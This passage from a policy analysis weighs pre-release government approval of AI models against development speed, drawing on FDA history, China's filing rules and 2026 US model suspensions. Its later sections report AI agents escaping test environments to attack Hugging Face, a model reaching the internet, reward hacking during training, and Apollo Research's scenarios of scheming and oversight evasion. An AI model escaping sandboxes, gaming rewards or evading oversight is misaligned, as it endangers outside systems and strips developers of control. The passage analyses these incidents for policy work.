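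A long delay would also force followers to solve more problems themselves, because they could no longer learn from the leader's products. They would waste effort repeating the leader's work, but might end up better able to compete. Bostrom notes that companies carry out open research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill to keep up with the state of the art. If the regulator refused approval, followers could not copy the model at all, but a rule that covered only models would still let the developer publish a paper about the method.

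Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier put the lag at three months. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The leading open-weight model for those capabilities in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

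The real gap may be larger than public benchmarks show. *How far behind are open models* compares them with private benchmarks, which developers can't prepare for as easily, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse.

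None of these figures separates copying from independent discovery. If followers mostly copy, delaying the release of closed models by two months would delay followers by nearly as long. If they mostly make the same discoveries themselves, they would catch up on their usual schedule, and the delay would only shorten the leader's time alone in the market.

In the second case, if American closed models had to wait four months for review, each one would reach customers at about the same time as a comparable open-weight model from a developer that the American regulator doesn't control. Cloutier and colleagues think the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and multi-step tasks behind Anthropic's growth, so customers would have a reasonable alternative. A national regulator that took four months or more could therefore erase most of its own developers' commercial lead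 without slowing the developers following them.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how these costs depend on a developer's use of its own model. Let *s* be the share of the model's value that comes from internal use, and *p* the probability of approval. Review takes *d* months, and without it the model would sell for *L* months before a newer one replaced it. The share of the model's value left to the developer is then:

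*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p* × (1 − *d*/*L*)

The developer keeps the internal value, *s*, whatever the regulator decides. It gets the rest only if the regulator approves the model, and only for the selling time that remains after the review. The formula holds for *d* up to *L*. The table assumes *L* = 6, and all its inputs are invented.

| Review | Value left if *s* = 0.25 | Value left if *s* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
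| 1 month, approval certain | 87.5% | 95.8% |
| 3 months, approval certain | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 1 month, 50% chance of approval | 56.3% | 85.4% |
| Refusal, or a 6-month review | 25% | 75% |

In every row, the developer with more internal use loses only a third as much as the other. The loss equals (1 − *s*) × [1 − *p*(1 − *d*/*L*)]. The bracketed part depends on the review and is the same for both developers, but 1 − *s* is 0.75 for the developer with less internal use and 0.25 for the one with more. As companies use their models for more of their own work, including building later models, the same rule would deter them less. This is a problem for anyone who wants to slow development with a publication rule, because the rule would have the least effect on a model used mainly for AI research.

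A 50% chance of refusal costs a developer that depends on sales more than a guaranteed three-month wait. Clear standards that let the company predict the outcome would remove much of that cost, even if the review took just as long.

Reducing a model's value to its developer does not necessarily slow its development. Suppose the model costs 60% of its full value to build. A developer expecting a one-month review and certain approval would go ahead at either level of internal use. If the chance of approval were 50%, the developer with *s* = 0.25 would expect to get back 56.3% of that value and would drop the project, but the one with *s* = 0.75 would expect 85.4% and would still build the model. Small delays may therefore have no effect unless a project is already close to being unprofitable.

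The formula also spreads sales evenly over the model's life. A new model probably earns most while it is ahead of its rivals, so losing an early month may cost more than a sixth. The formula ignores sales of the old model during the review, too. "Value" should therefore mean the gain from replacing the old model, not the new model's total revenue.

### When every rival has to wait

The calculation treats *L* as fixed, but a model's selling life depends on when a better one comes out. If only one developer must wait a month, it loses that month of sales for good, because its rivals' next models still arrive on time. When every developer must wait, the next models also arrive a month late, so each company still gets its six months of sales. The 87.5% in the first row would then be closer to 100%.

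Developers can also train the next model while the regulator reviews the current one. If a company finishes models in January and July and each review takes a month, it publishes them in February and August, still six months apart. The delay doesn't accumulate unless it deprives the company of money or information it needs to build the next model.

If developers submit eight models a year and the regulator can review only four, a backlog builds and each model waits longer than the one before. The regulator's staffing then limits how many models companies can release, but not how many they can train.

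Rivals abroad and smaller companies below the training-compute threshold might not have to wait, so a developer could still lose ground to them.

### New drugs after 1962

Government reviews of AI releases in the United States and China are too recent to show long-run effects on development, but drug regulation has a much longer record. From 1938, American drug makers had to show the FDA that a drug was safe, but their application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time. In 1962 Congress also required them to prove that the drug worked, ended automatic approval and gave the FDA control over trials on people.

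In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 amendments. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs each year from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs companies had already introduced. He then used the model to forecast the years after the law changed. The forecast averaged 41 new drugs a year, almost the same as before 1962, but companies introduced about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

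A comparison with Britain also suggested that the law reduced the number of new drugs. American companies and their foreign competitors introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs in the United States as in Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Peltzman thought this might understate the effect, because British companies also wanted to sell in America and the law would have discouraged some of their drugs too.

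Having fewer new drugs would be no loss if the law had kept out only ineffective ones. Peltzman looked for signs of this in sales over time, hospital purchases and lists of drugs that state welfare programmes would pay for, and found little. Evaluations by the American Medical Association gave the law more support. Using them, he classified 8 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. He considered the statistical evidence too weak and concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same results.

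He estimated that patients lost benefits worth $300–400 million a year, while the money saved on ineffective drugs was $100–150 million at most. He then cut the savings figure by more than half. Reduced competition added about $50 million to drug prices. He compared the law to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year.

The main weakness is the forecast. Peltzman had only 15 yearly figures to predict the next eight years from, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. His model attributed that earlier fall to changes in demand. But it did not account for new drugs becoming harder to find, so any such change after 1962 would look like an effect of the law.

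*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, makes this criticism and lists other possible causes of the decline in new drugs. Companies might have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, had made doctors and manufacturers more cautious, and companies might have adopted more expensive safety tests even without a law. New drugs had also become less common in European countries with looser rules. Still, a separate study by Grabowski and Vernon calls regulation a major factor in the higher cost and risk of innovation.

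Whatever the reason, the cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972, according to one estimate that Grabowski and colleagues cite. About a third of drugs that entered human trials in the 1950s reached the market, compared with fewer than a tenth later. This suggests that much of the burden came from producing evidence, including evidence on drugs that failed, rather than from waiting for the FDA to read it.

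Studies of the "drug lag" measured when medicines became available. *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports a University of Rochester team's comparison of nine areas of treatment in the United States and Britain from 1962 to early 1979. Three to four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many came to Britain first. American patients waited longer, but that is not direct evidence that drug companies were inventing more slowly. An AI approval rule could likewise delay access for users in one country while developers kept improving the model.

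In 1997 Congress shortened the FDA's deadline for standard reviews to ten months, with six for priority drugs. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker used approval times from 1950 to 2004 to test whether deadlines made drugs less safe. They reported more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, though FDA staff disputed the data. If the effect is real, a short statutory deadline for AI reviews would save developers money partly by making the reviews worse.

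Peltzman's figures don't apply directly to AI. He measured the effect of adding an effectiveness test to a system that already required safety approval, and the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law. Most AI proposals concern only safety. Peltzman left safety benefits out of his main calculation, although he reported that a companion analysis of unusually harmful and unusually valuable drugs increased the estimated net cost.

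A drug company also gets almost nothing from a medicine it cannot sell, so *s* is close to zero. An AI developer can use an unapproved model internally the same day, so a refusal should deter AI developers less than drug companies. But AI models sell for a much shorter time. A one-year delay takes a tenth of the sales period of a drug that sells for ten years, while a one-month delay takes a sixth of the period for a model that sells for six months.

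### Approval can also bring in buyers

Approval may increase sales if customers trust a product more once a regulator has examined it. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010) model this formally in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*. In their model, companies have to run experiments before they can sell, and the regulator keeps out some of the worst products. Buyers are then less uncertain about the products on the market, so they may buy more.

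In a footnote, Peltzman accepted that reliable public testing might raise demand for new drugs enough to outweigh the cost of complying, which would lead companies to introduce more of them. But by his count, they introduced fewer.

Sales per drug are harder to interpret. In figures from Grabowski and colleagues, a new drug's average annual sales in its first three years rose from about $1.7 million for drugs introduced in 1957–61 to $3.2 million for those introduced in 1967–71. But the same figures imply that the whole prescription market more than doubled, so the average new drug's share of it fell slightly. Greater trust may have helped the market grow, but so may rising incomes and wider insurance.

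Approval would probably increase demand for AI most among customers who need to justify a purchase to someone else, such as hospitals and banks. They may now be holding back because they cannot judge a model's safety themselves. If approval persuaded them to buy, a rule meant to restrain development would help fund it by bringing in money for the next training run.

The theory holds only if buyers have good reason to trust the test. In their working paper, Carpenter and colleagues assume that the regulator relies on observable, unbiased experiments whose results nobody can predict. Evaluations of frontier models don't reliably meet those conditions, since the developer often runs the tests and the model may detect that it is being tested. Approval might still reassure customers, but some of the extra sales would then come from confidence that the evidence didn't justify.

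### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI slowed its own development much more directly in 2026 by stopping some of its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) says the model involved was unreleased.

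OpenAI gave details of its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August and restarted on 28 August. The company said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covered.

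The new measures were a response to both the attack and early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, according to the company's account in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune reported that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. A release delay would instead have made customers wait while training continued.

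A second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, puts the pause at 11 days, so it began around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is hard to reconcile with that start date unless OpenAI waited more than two weeks to act.

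The September pause also stopped OpenAI from running frontier models internally. This held back the internal value, *s* in the formula, which a publication rule does not restrict. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before resuming training.

Together, the two pauses lasted less than four weeks, and the company decided when each would end. Outsiders had only a limited view of the repairs. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

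## What has happened where AI releases already face government review?

OpenAI chose to pause its own training, but governments have also held back AI models. China has reviewed AI services before their public launch since August 2023, and in June 2026 American officials suspended or restricted three frontier models. Neither country is an ideal test of requiring approval before release, because Chinese officials look mainly for forbidden content and American developers take part voluntarily, at least officially. Still, both cases show how developers responded to government review.

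### China's review of public services

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any public chatbot, to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. This is officially a filing, not a licence, but it works much like approval before release because officials test the service themselves and a company can't properly launch until they accept the filing.

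Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A draft from April 2023 had mentioned research and development of such products, but the final text replaced this with the exemption. Under the Measures, a Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without asking the CAC. This is close to the rule critics have in mind, which would apply only to publication.

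In February 2024 TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, set out what the assessment should contain. It listed 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and breaches of privacy. A provider samples at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In separate samples, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The committee also told developers to watch for models that could deceive people or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for either risk.

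A model could give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass China's review. A government might accept that error rate for political remarks, but not for help with weapons. China's experience is therefore useful for studying how developers behave when they must wait for permission, but it is weak evidence on whether officials can recognise a dangerous model.

Baidu, the search company, had one of the first long waits. It presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, five and a half months later. For most of that time the government was still writing the rules. Baidu kept working during the wait and in June announced a better underlying model, Ernie 3.5, when most people still could not use the first version. It announced Ernie 4.0 in October.

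Later applicants in China also faced delays. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that one company had failed its first test for reasons officials did not make clear, and that the whole process had taken months. In June 2025 it reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was holding up AI features that Apple and Alibaba had prepared for iPhones in China, and linked the delay to the trade dispute with the United States. If that is right, the regulator was using its power to review content as leverage in the dispute.

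The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reported that 302 generative AI services had completed its filing process by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and 611 by the start of November. The average rose from about 20 a month in 2024 to about 38 a month between those two dates in 2025, so the regulator was at least handling more cases. Many of the services are specialised products, not frontier models. The CAC publishes successful filings but not refusals or waiting times, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it rejects filings.

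### Chinese models since 2023

There is little sign that Chinese developers have fallen further behind American ones, as they should have if the review had badly slowed development. At the start of 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the gap at roughly six months in January, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which CNBC judged to have largely caught up with the newest American models.

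The gap has many causes, and the review may be one of the smaller ones. American export controls hold Chinese companies back by limiting the advanced chips they can buy, while learning from American models helps them catch up. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country came close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips. The steady gap doesn't rule out that Chinese developers would have been a little further ahead without the review, but it is evidence against the claim that a publication rule would halt development.

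Chinese developers also disclosed a good deal in these years. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and a paper explaining how the model was trained, and Moonshot and Z.ai have since published the weights of their leading models. The Measures may have had little effect on these disclosures, because they cover services offered to the public in China, and a company that posts weights on a foreign website is not clearly offering one. Open weights also let a company that is short of chips reach foreign users who run the model on their own machines.

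None of this shows what Chinese companies keep unpublished. Because of the exemption, the Measures give officials who review a chatbot no reason to ask what else its developer has built.

### From Hassett's comparison to the June order

The US government began testing unreleased models by agreement in 2024. On 5 May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, access to their models. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

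In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic limited the release itself, before any government had publicly asked it to. After the announcement, some officials wanted more government review. Early in May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the review the White House was planning to the FDA's approval of drugs.

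The draft order was much weaker than Hassett's comparison to the FDA suggested. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, describes a voluntary scheme that would have given the government 90 days with a model before launch and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day, saying it "could have been a blocker". Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had each spoken to him in the preceding hours, according to Washington Post reporting that Görgen cites. Görgen objects to Hassett's comparison on the grounds that the FDA can't drop a review to avoid inconveniencing the industry.

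Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the maximum review period had fallen from 90 days to 30.

The order covers only cyber risks and does not address biological weapons or models that pursue goals of their own. Federal agencies were to design a classified test of a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would receive it early.

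The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) places the 30 days before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", though many news reports describe them as a period before public release. Government review therefore comes earlier than it would under a rule about general release. For developers who volunteer, this also settles whether partner access counts as publication.

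Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. This limits only what officials can claim to do under that section. It does not affect their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the country can count as exporting it, which probably explains why the order covered Anthropic's staff. The company could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched off both models for all its customers.

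The letter gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) for Fable 5. From what Anthropic had seen, the jailbreak involved asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish an account of the evidence.

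In the weeks before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private groups and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards. The model had therefore been through something like a voluntary pre-release review, but officials still pulled it within days. The same might have happened after a formal approval, since someone can find a jailbreak just after approval as easily as just before. The episode supports a power to recall models more than it supports a longer wait before launch.

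Anthropic argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new frontier releases, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Opinions differ on whether the directive amounted to licensing. Insurance Journal (2026) argued that the administration had done what the June order disclaimed. The directive worked like a licence requirement because Anthropic could not give foreigners access until officials agreed. But it covered only two named models from one company, after their release, and no other developer had to seek approval.

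On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, and on 30 June it removed the remaining restrictions on both models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban had also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, who were among those with the best reason to use the models.

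The public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic kept using the models internally during those weeks. Knowing this would help test the critics' argument. The directive applied to foreign nationals, so American employees could apparently have kept using both models lawfully. Anthropic wrote in one place that it had to disable them for all its customers and in another that it was removing access for "all users", which might or might not include staff. If American staff kept using them, the suspension stopped public use but left part of the internal risk in place. For foreign staff, the directive went further than a publication rule would, because it restricted internal use directly.

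### The restricted start of GPT-5.6

On the day Anthropic regained limited use of Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had agreed to this at the government's request, but said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

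Trump's allies argued about it. Sacks wrote that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after its restricted release began.

GPT-5.6's release resembled a system of prior approval more closely than Fable 5's did. Officials had a say in who could use the model before the public could, and OpenAI waited. No statute required it to wait, but it had watched the government switch off a rival's products two weeks earlier, and that probably affected its decision. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* had already warned that taking part might be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refused could expect national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

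### What Gold Eagle does

In mid-July the government launched Gold Eagle, and accounts of its purpose conflict. The White House (2026) describes it as a clearinghouse where government and industry collect and check reports of software flaws and get the flaws fixed quickly. The White House announcement contains nothing about approving models.

On 17 July CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the latest frontier models. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the early users of their cyber models through their own programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In a repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), one anonymous source says that Gold Eagle would have the White House decide who got new models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said companies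 alone decided their timing and scope.

Some of the confusion may come from the order, which creates the clearinghouse in one section and, in another, gives officials a role in choosing trusted partners under the voluntary framework. CNBC's source may have mixed up the two, or officials may have been planning to use the clearinghouse to choose partners. The claim that Gold Eagle is an approval scheme rests on anonymous sources. The evidence that officials influenced who got early access is much stronger, because OpenAI said so in June.

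### A framework that only participants can read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished its voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day staff went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the administration did not plan to publish it.

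Outsiders therefore don't know the threshold at which a model is covered or who the trusted partners are. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the decision "baffling". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies not invited to the meeting could not see the contents either.

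Keeping the review framework secret has given large developers an advantage, because they can plan a release around rules that smaller rivals can only guess at. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. Those developers most need to know the threshold for review, because they cannot recall a model once it is released.

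The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A separate White House accord that six companies signed in late September is also voluntary. Congress has not passed the MONITOR Act or any other bill that would make review compulsory.

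### Did American releases and development slow?

Releases did slow, but not for long:

| Model | Restriction | End of restriction | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Suspended 12 June | 30 June | 18 |
| Mythos 5 | Suspended 12 June | Limited access 26 June; controls lifted 30 June | 14 to 18 |
| GPT-5.6 | Approved customers only from 26 June | General release 9 July | 13 |

If a model sells for six months, 13 days is about 7% of that time and 18 days about 10%. The suspension probably did more harm than an equally long wait before release would have, because customers had already built the models into their work. Gartner, a research firm, told clients that no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using.

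These are only the delays that became public. A company that postponed a launch after a private conversation with officials would appear to have made its own choice. Developers also hold models back for their own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. The review could have a larger effect on releases than the table shows, but outsiders can't measure it without published rules or records.

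Sacks pointed to Kimi K3, which appeared eight days after GPT-5.6's general release, as a warning. "This is how you lose the AI race", he wrote, arguing that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. No American review binds Moonshot, but a restriction of two or three weeks can't explain how it trained a model that nearly matched the frontier, which takes months. Moonshot is also based in China, which for three years has required companies to get clearance before launching public chatbots, so its success is poor evidence that such a requirement loses the race.

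It is harder to judge whether capability growth slowed. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score per model. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, after the summer's restrictions. That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch measured for the frontier since September 2024.

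The index shows no slowdown, but one would hardly be visible so soon. At 14 points a year, stopping all frontier development for the 18 days of the suspension would have held the index back by about 0.7 points. Epoch's score for a single older model, OpenAI's o1, has differed by 0.4 points between editions of its tables. OpenAI must also have done much of the work on Astra before the June order. A lasting effect on investment or research plans would take a year or more to show up, and would then be hard to separate from the effects of OpenAI's pauses that summer.

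Development did not immediately collapse over the summer. Even the suspension did not require Anthropic to stop training, and the company says it kept selling all its other models.

### Secrecy on the government's side

In the summer of 2026, the public learned about most of the restrictions from the developers, although critics predict that developers will disclose less once officials start reviewing their models. Anthropic published its account of the directive on the day it arrived, and OpenAI explained why it was limiting GPT-5.6 and what it disliked about the process. Neither could easily have kept quiet, because customers would have noticed that the models were missing. A company that had not yet announced its model would not have faced that pressure.

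Developers were already disclosing less before the review began. Large AI companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic assessment, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of the questions changed between editions, so part of the drop may come from the scoring. Still, anyone who blames the review for greater secrecy in 2027 will have to show that the trend got worse after the review began.

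The US government became less open. It posted details of its May testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on the Commerce Department's website when it announced them, but the details later disappeared, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026). De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. She adds that about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by August, and officials had not published how they chose those organisations.

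Some of this secrecy is useful, because developers could train their models to pass public cyber tests, and attackers could learn from the tests which abilities officials feared most. Companies will also share more with a reviewer that protects their trade secrets. These reasons justify secrecy about the tests and the models, but not about the rules. De Mooy points out that export controls on encryption long used public thresholds, such as the length of a key in bits, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the maximum length of a review and the number of models they had restricted.

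Government review could also limit what other reviewers learn. Conner lists among the open questions whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before launch. If the framework prohibits such sharing, one of the few outside bodies able to check a frontier model would lose access under a rule the US government will not publish, even though the developer was willing to share.

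## How much of the danger arises before publication?

The government reviews in China and the United States mostly concerned models about to be released to customers. METR argued in January 2025 that a check at this point misses much of the danger. Testing before release suits cars and toys, it wrote, because they mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company that built it.

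Theft is the simplest example of a danger before publication, because if a regulator refused to approve a dangerous model, its weights would still be on the developer's computers. A thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, and someone who stole only the research methods could train a similar one. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories must have strong security long before anyone uses the results.

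Employees could also misuse a model, and METR thinks the public would not want a few people deciding in secret how to use an extremely powerful one. METR also worries about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent working inside the company might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. Some of this could happen during training, before anyone had a finished model to test.

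The main publicly known incidents of 2025 and 2026 include many in which agents did things their developers had not intended, but no theft of an unreleased frontier model and no proven misuse by a developer's own staff. That doesn't show that theft or staff misuse is rare, since a company may not notice a theft and has good reason to keep quiet about misuse by an employee.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites Meta's LLaMA as a model that spread without its developer's consent. Meta sent the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies were circulating online about a week later. Because the leak came from partner access, a rule that treated such access as publication would have covered it.

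### Apollo Research's two scenarios

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, focuses on two ways internal deployment could go badly wrong. It first describes the conditions inside a company. Staff may use models without the safeguards that customers get, including "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. The company may also let a model change the code that trains its successors. The report offered this as speculation because there was no public evidence about such permissions in 2025.

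The first scenario is loss of control. A company uses an AI system to improve its AI research, and the system runs into obstacles such as safety reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. Getting around them produces better results, so training rewards it for doing so. After many rounds of training, it habitually evades oversight and gathers resources, and it hides this from its developers. Stix and colleagues call such hidden pursuit of the wrong goals "scheming". Meanwhile, the system helps build its successors, which replace it faster than people can check them. By the time anyone notices, copies may be running throughout the company.

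OpenAI later found evidence for one step in this sequence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit flaws in their surroundings when their proper tools weren't working, and some were rewarded for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and was rewarded for success. This supports the claim that training can teach a system to get around restrictions. It is much weaker evidence for scheming, because nobody has shown that these agents were hiding a lasting goal.

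In the second scenario, the danger comes from the people who control the AI. If a company's own AI makes its research much faster, its models could improve rapidly through better software alone. Outsiders watching for new data centres or large chip orders would see nothing unusual. A few executives could end up with abilities in hacking, persuasion or military planning that rival a government's. Stix and colleagues think this could make a coup possible without the many accomplices that past coups have needed.

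For this to happen, the company would have to get far ahead and stay there without its staff leaking the secret. That looks difficult while the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. It would be easier if automated research widened the gap, as it does in the scenario. Requiring approval before publication would not help in either scenario, because the company would not need to publish anything.

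### The incidents by stage

The table sorts the main incidents by the stage at which they happened.

| Stage | What happened | When | Would approval before release have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI agents received rewards for exploiting flaws in their environment | Reported August 2026 | No, though a later test might have revealed the habit |
| Training | An OpenAI research model reached the internet | September 2026 | No |
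| Evaluation | Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations | From April 2026 | No |
| Evaluation | Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies | May 2026 | No |
| Evaluation | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | July 2026 | No |
| Before release, exact stage unclear | An OpenAI agent reached files on a Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Probably not |
| Internal deployment | No confirmed case among the main incidents | – | – |
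| After release | Spies used Claude against about 30 organisations | Detected September 2025, reported November | Possibly |

Three of the six incidents before release happened during tests, and none clearly happened during internal deployment, the stage that most worries Stix and colleagues. Companies may just be more likely to notice problems during tests, because they have to review test records to learn anything from them.

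Counting rows would also exaggerate the share of harm that comes before release. People use released models for fraud and harassment every day, but those cases rarely become well-known incidents. The incidents before release did little damage compared with what METR fears, and nobody is known to have been hurt. They show that an unreleased model can do harm outside the company, which some people doubted, but not that most harm arises this way.

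### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult test of hacking ability. About 1,200 of them contacted each other through a message board they had set up, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for the answers to the test.

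Two models took part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol had gone on general release two days before it began. The other model, a research prototype, did most of the work. OpenAI first called the prototype a "pre-release model" and a week later said it was never intended for public release. Both descriptions may be accurate, but if a law covered only models that a developer planned to publish, regulators would have to take the developer's word for its plans.

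A publication rule would not have applied to the prototype, and approving Sol for release would not have made this test safe. OpenAI wanted to measure the most the model could do, so it had reduced the model's tendency to refuse hacking requests and switched off the filters that protect the public version. A regulator who assessed the public version would have learned little about the version in the test.

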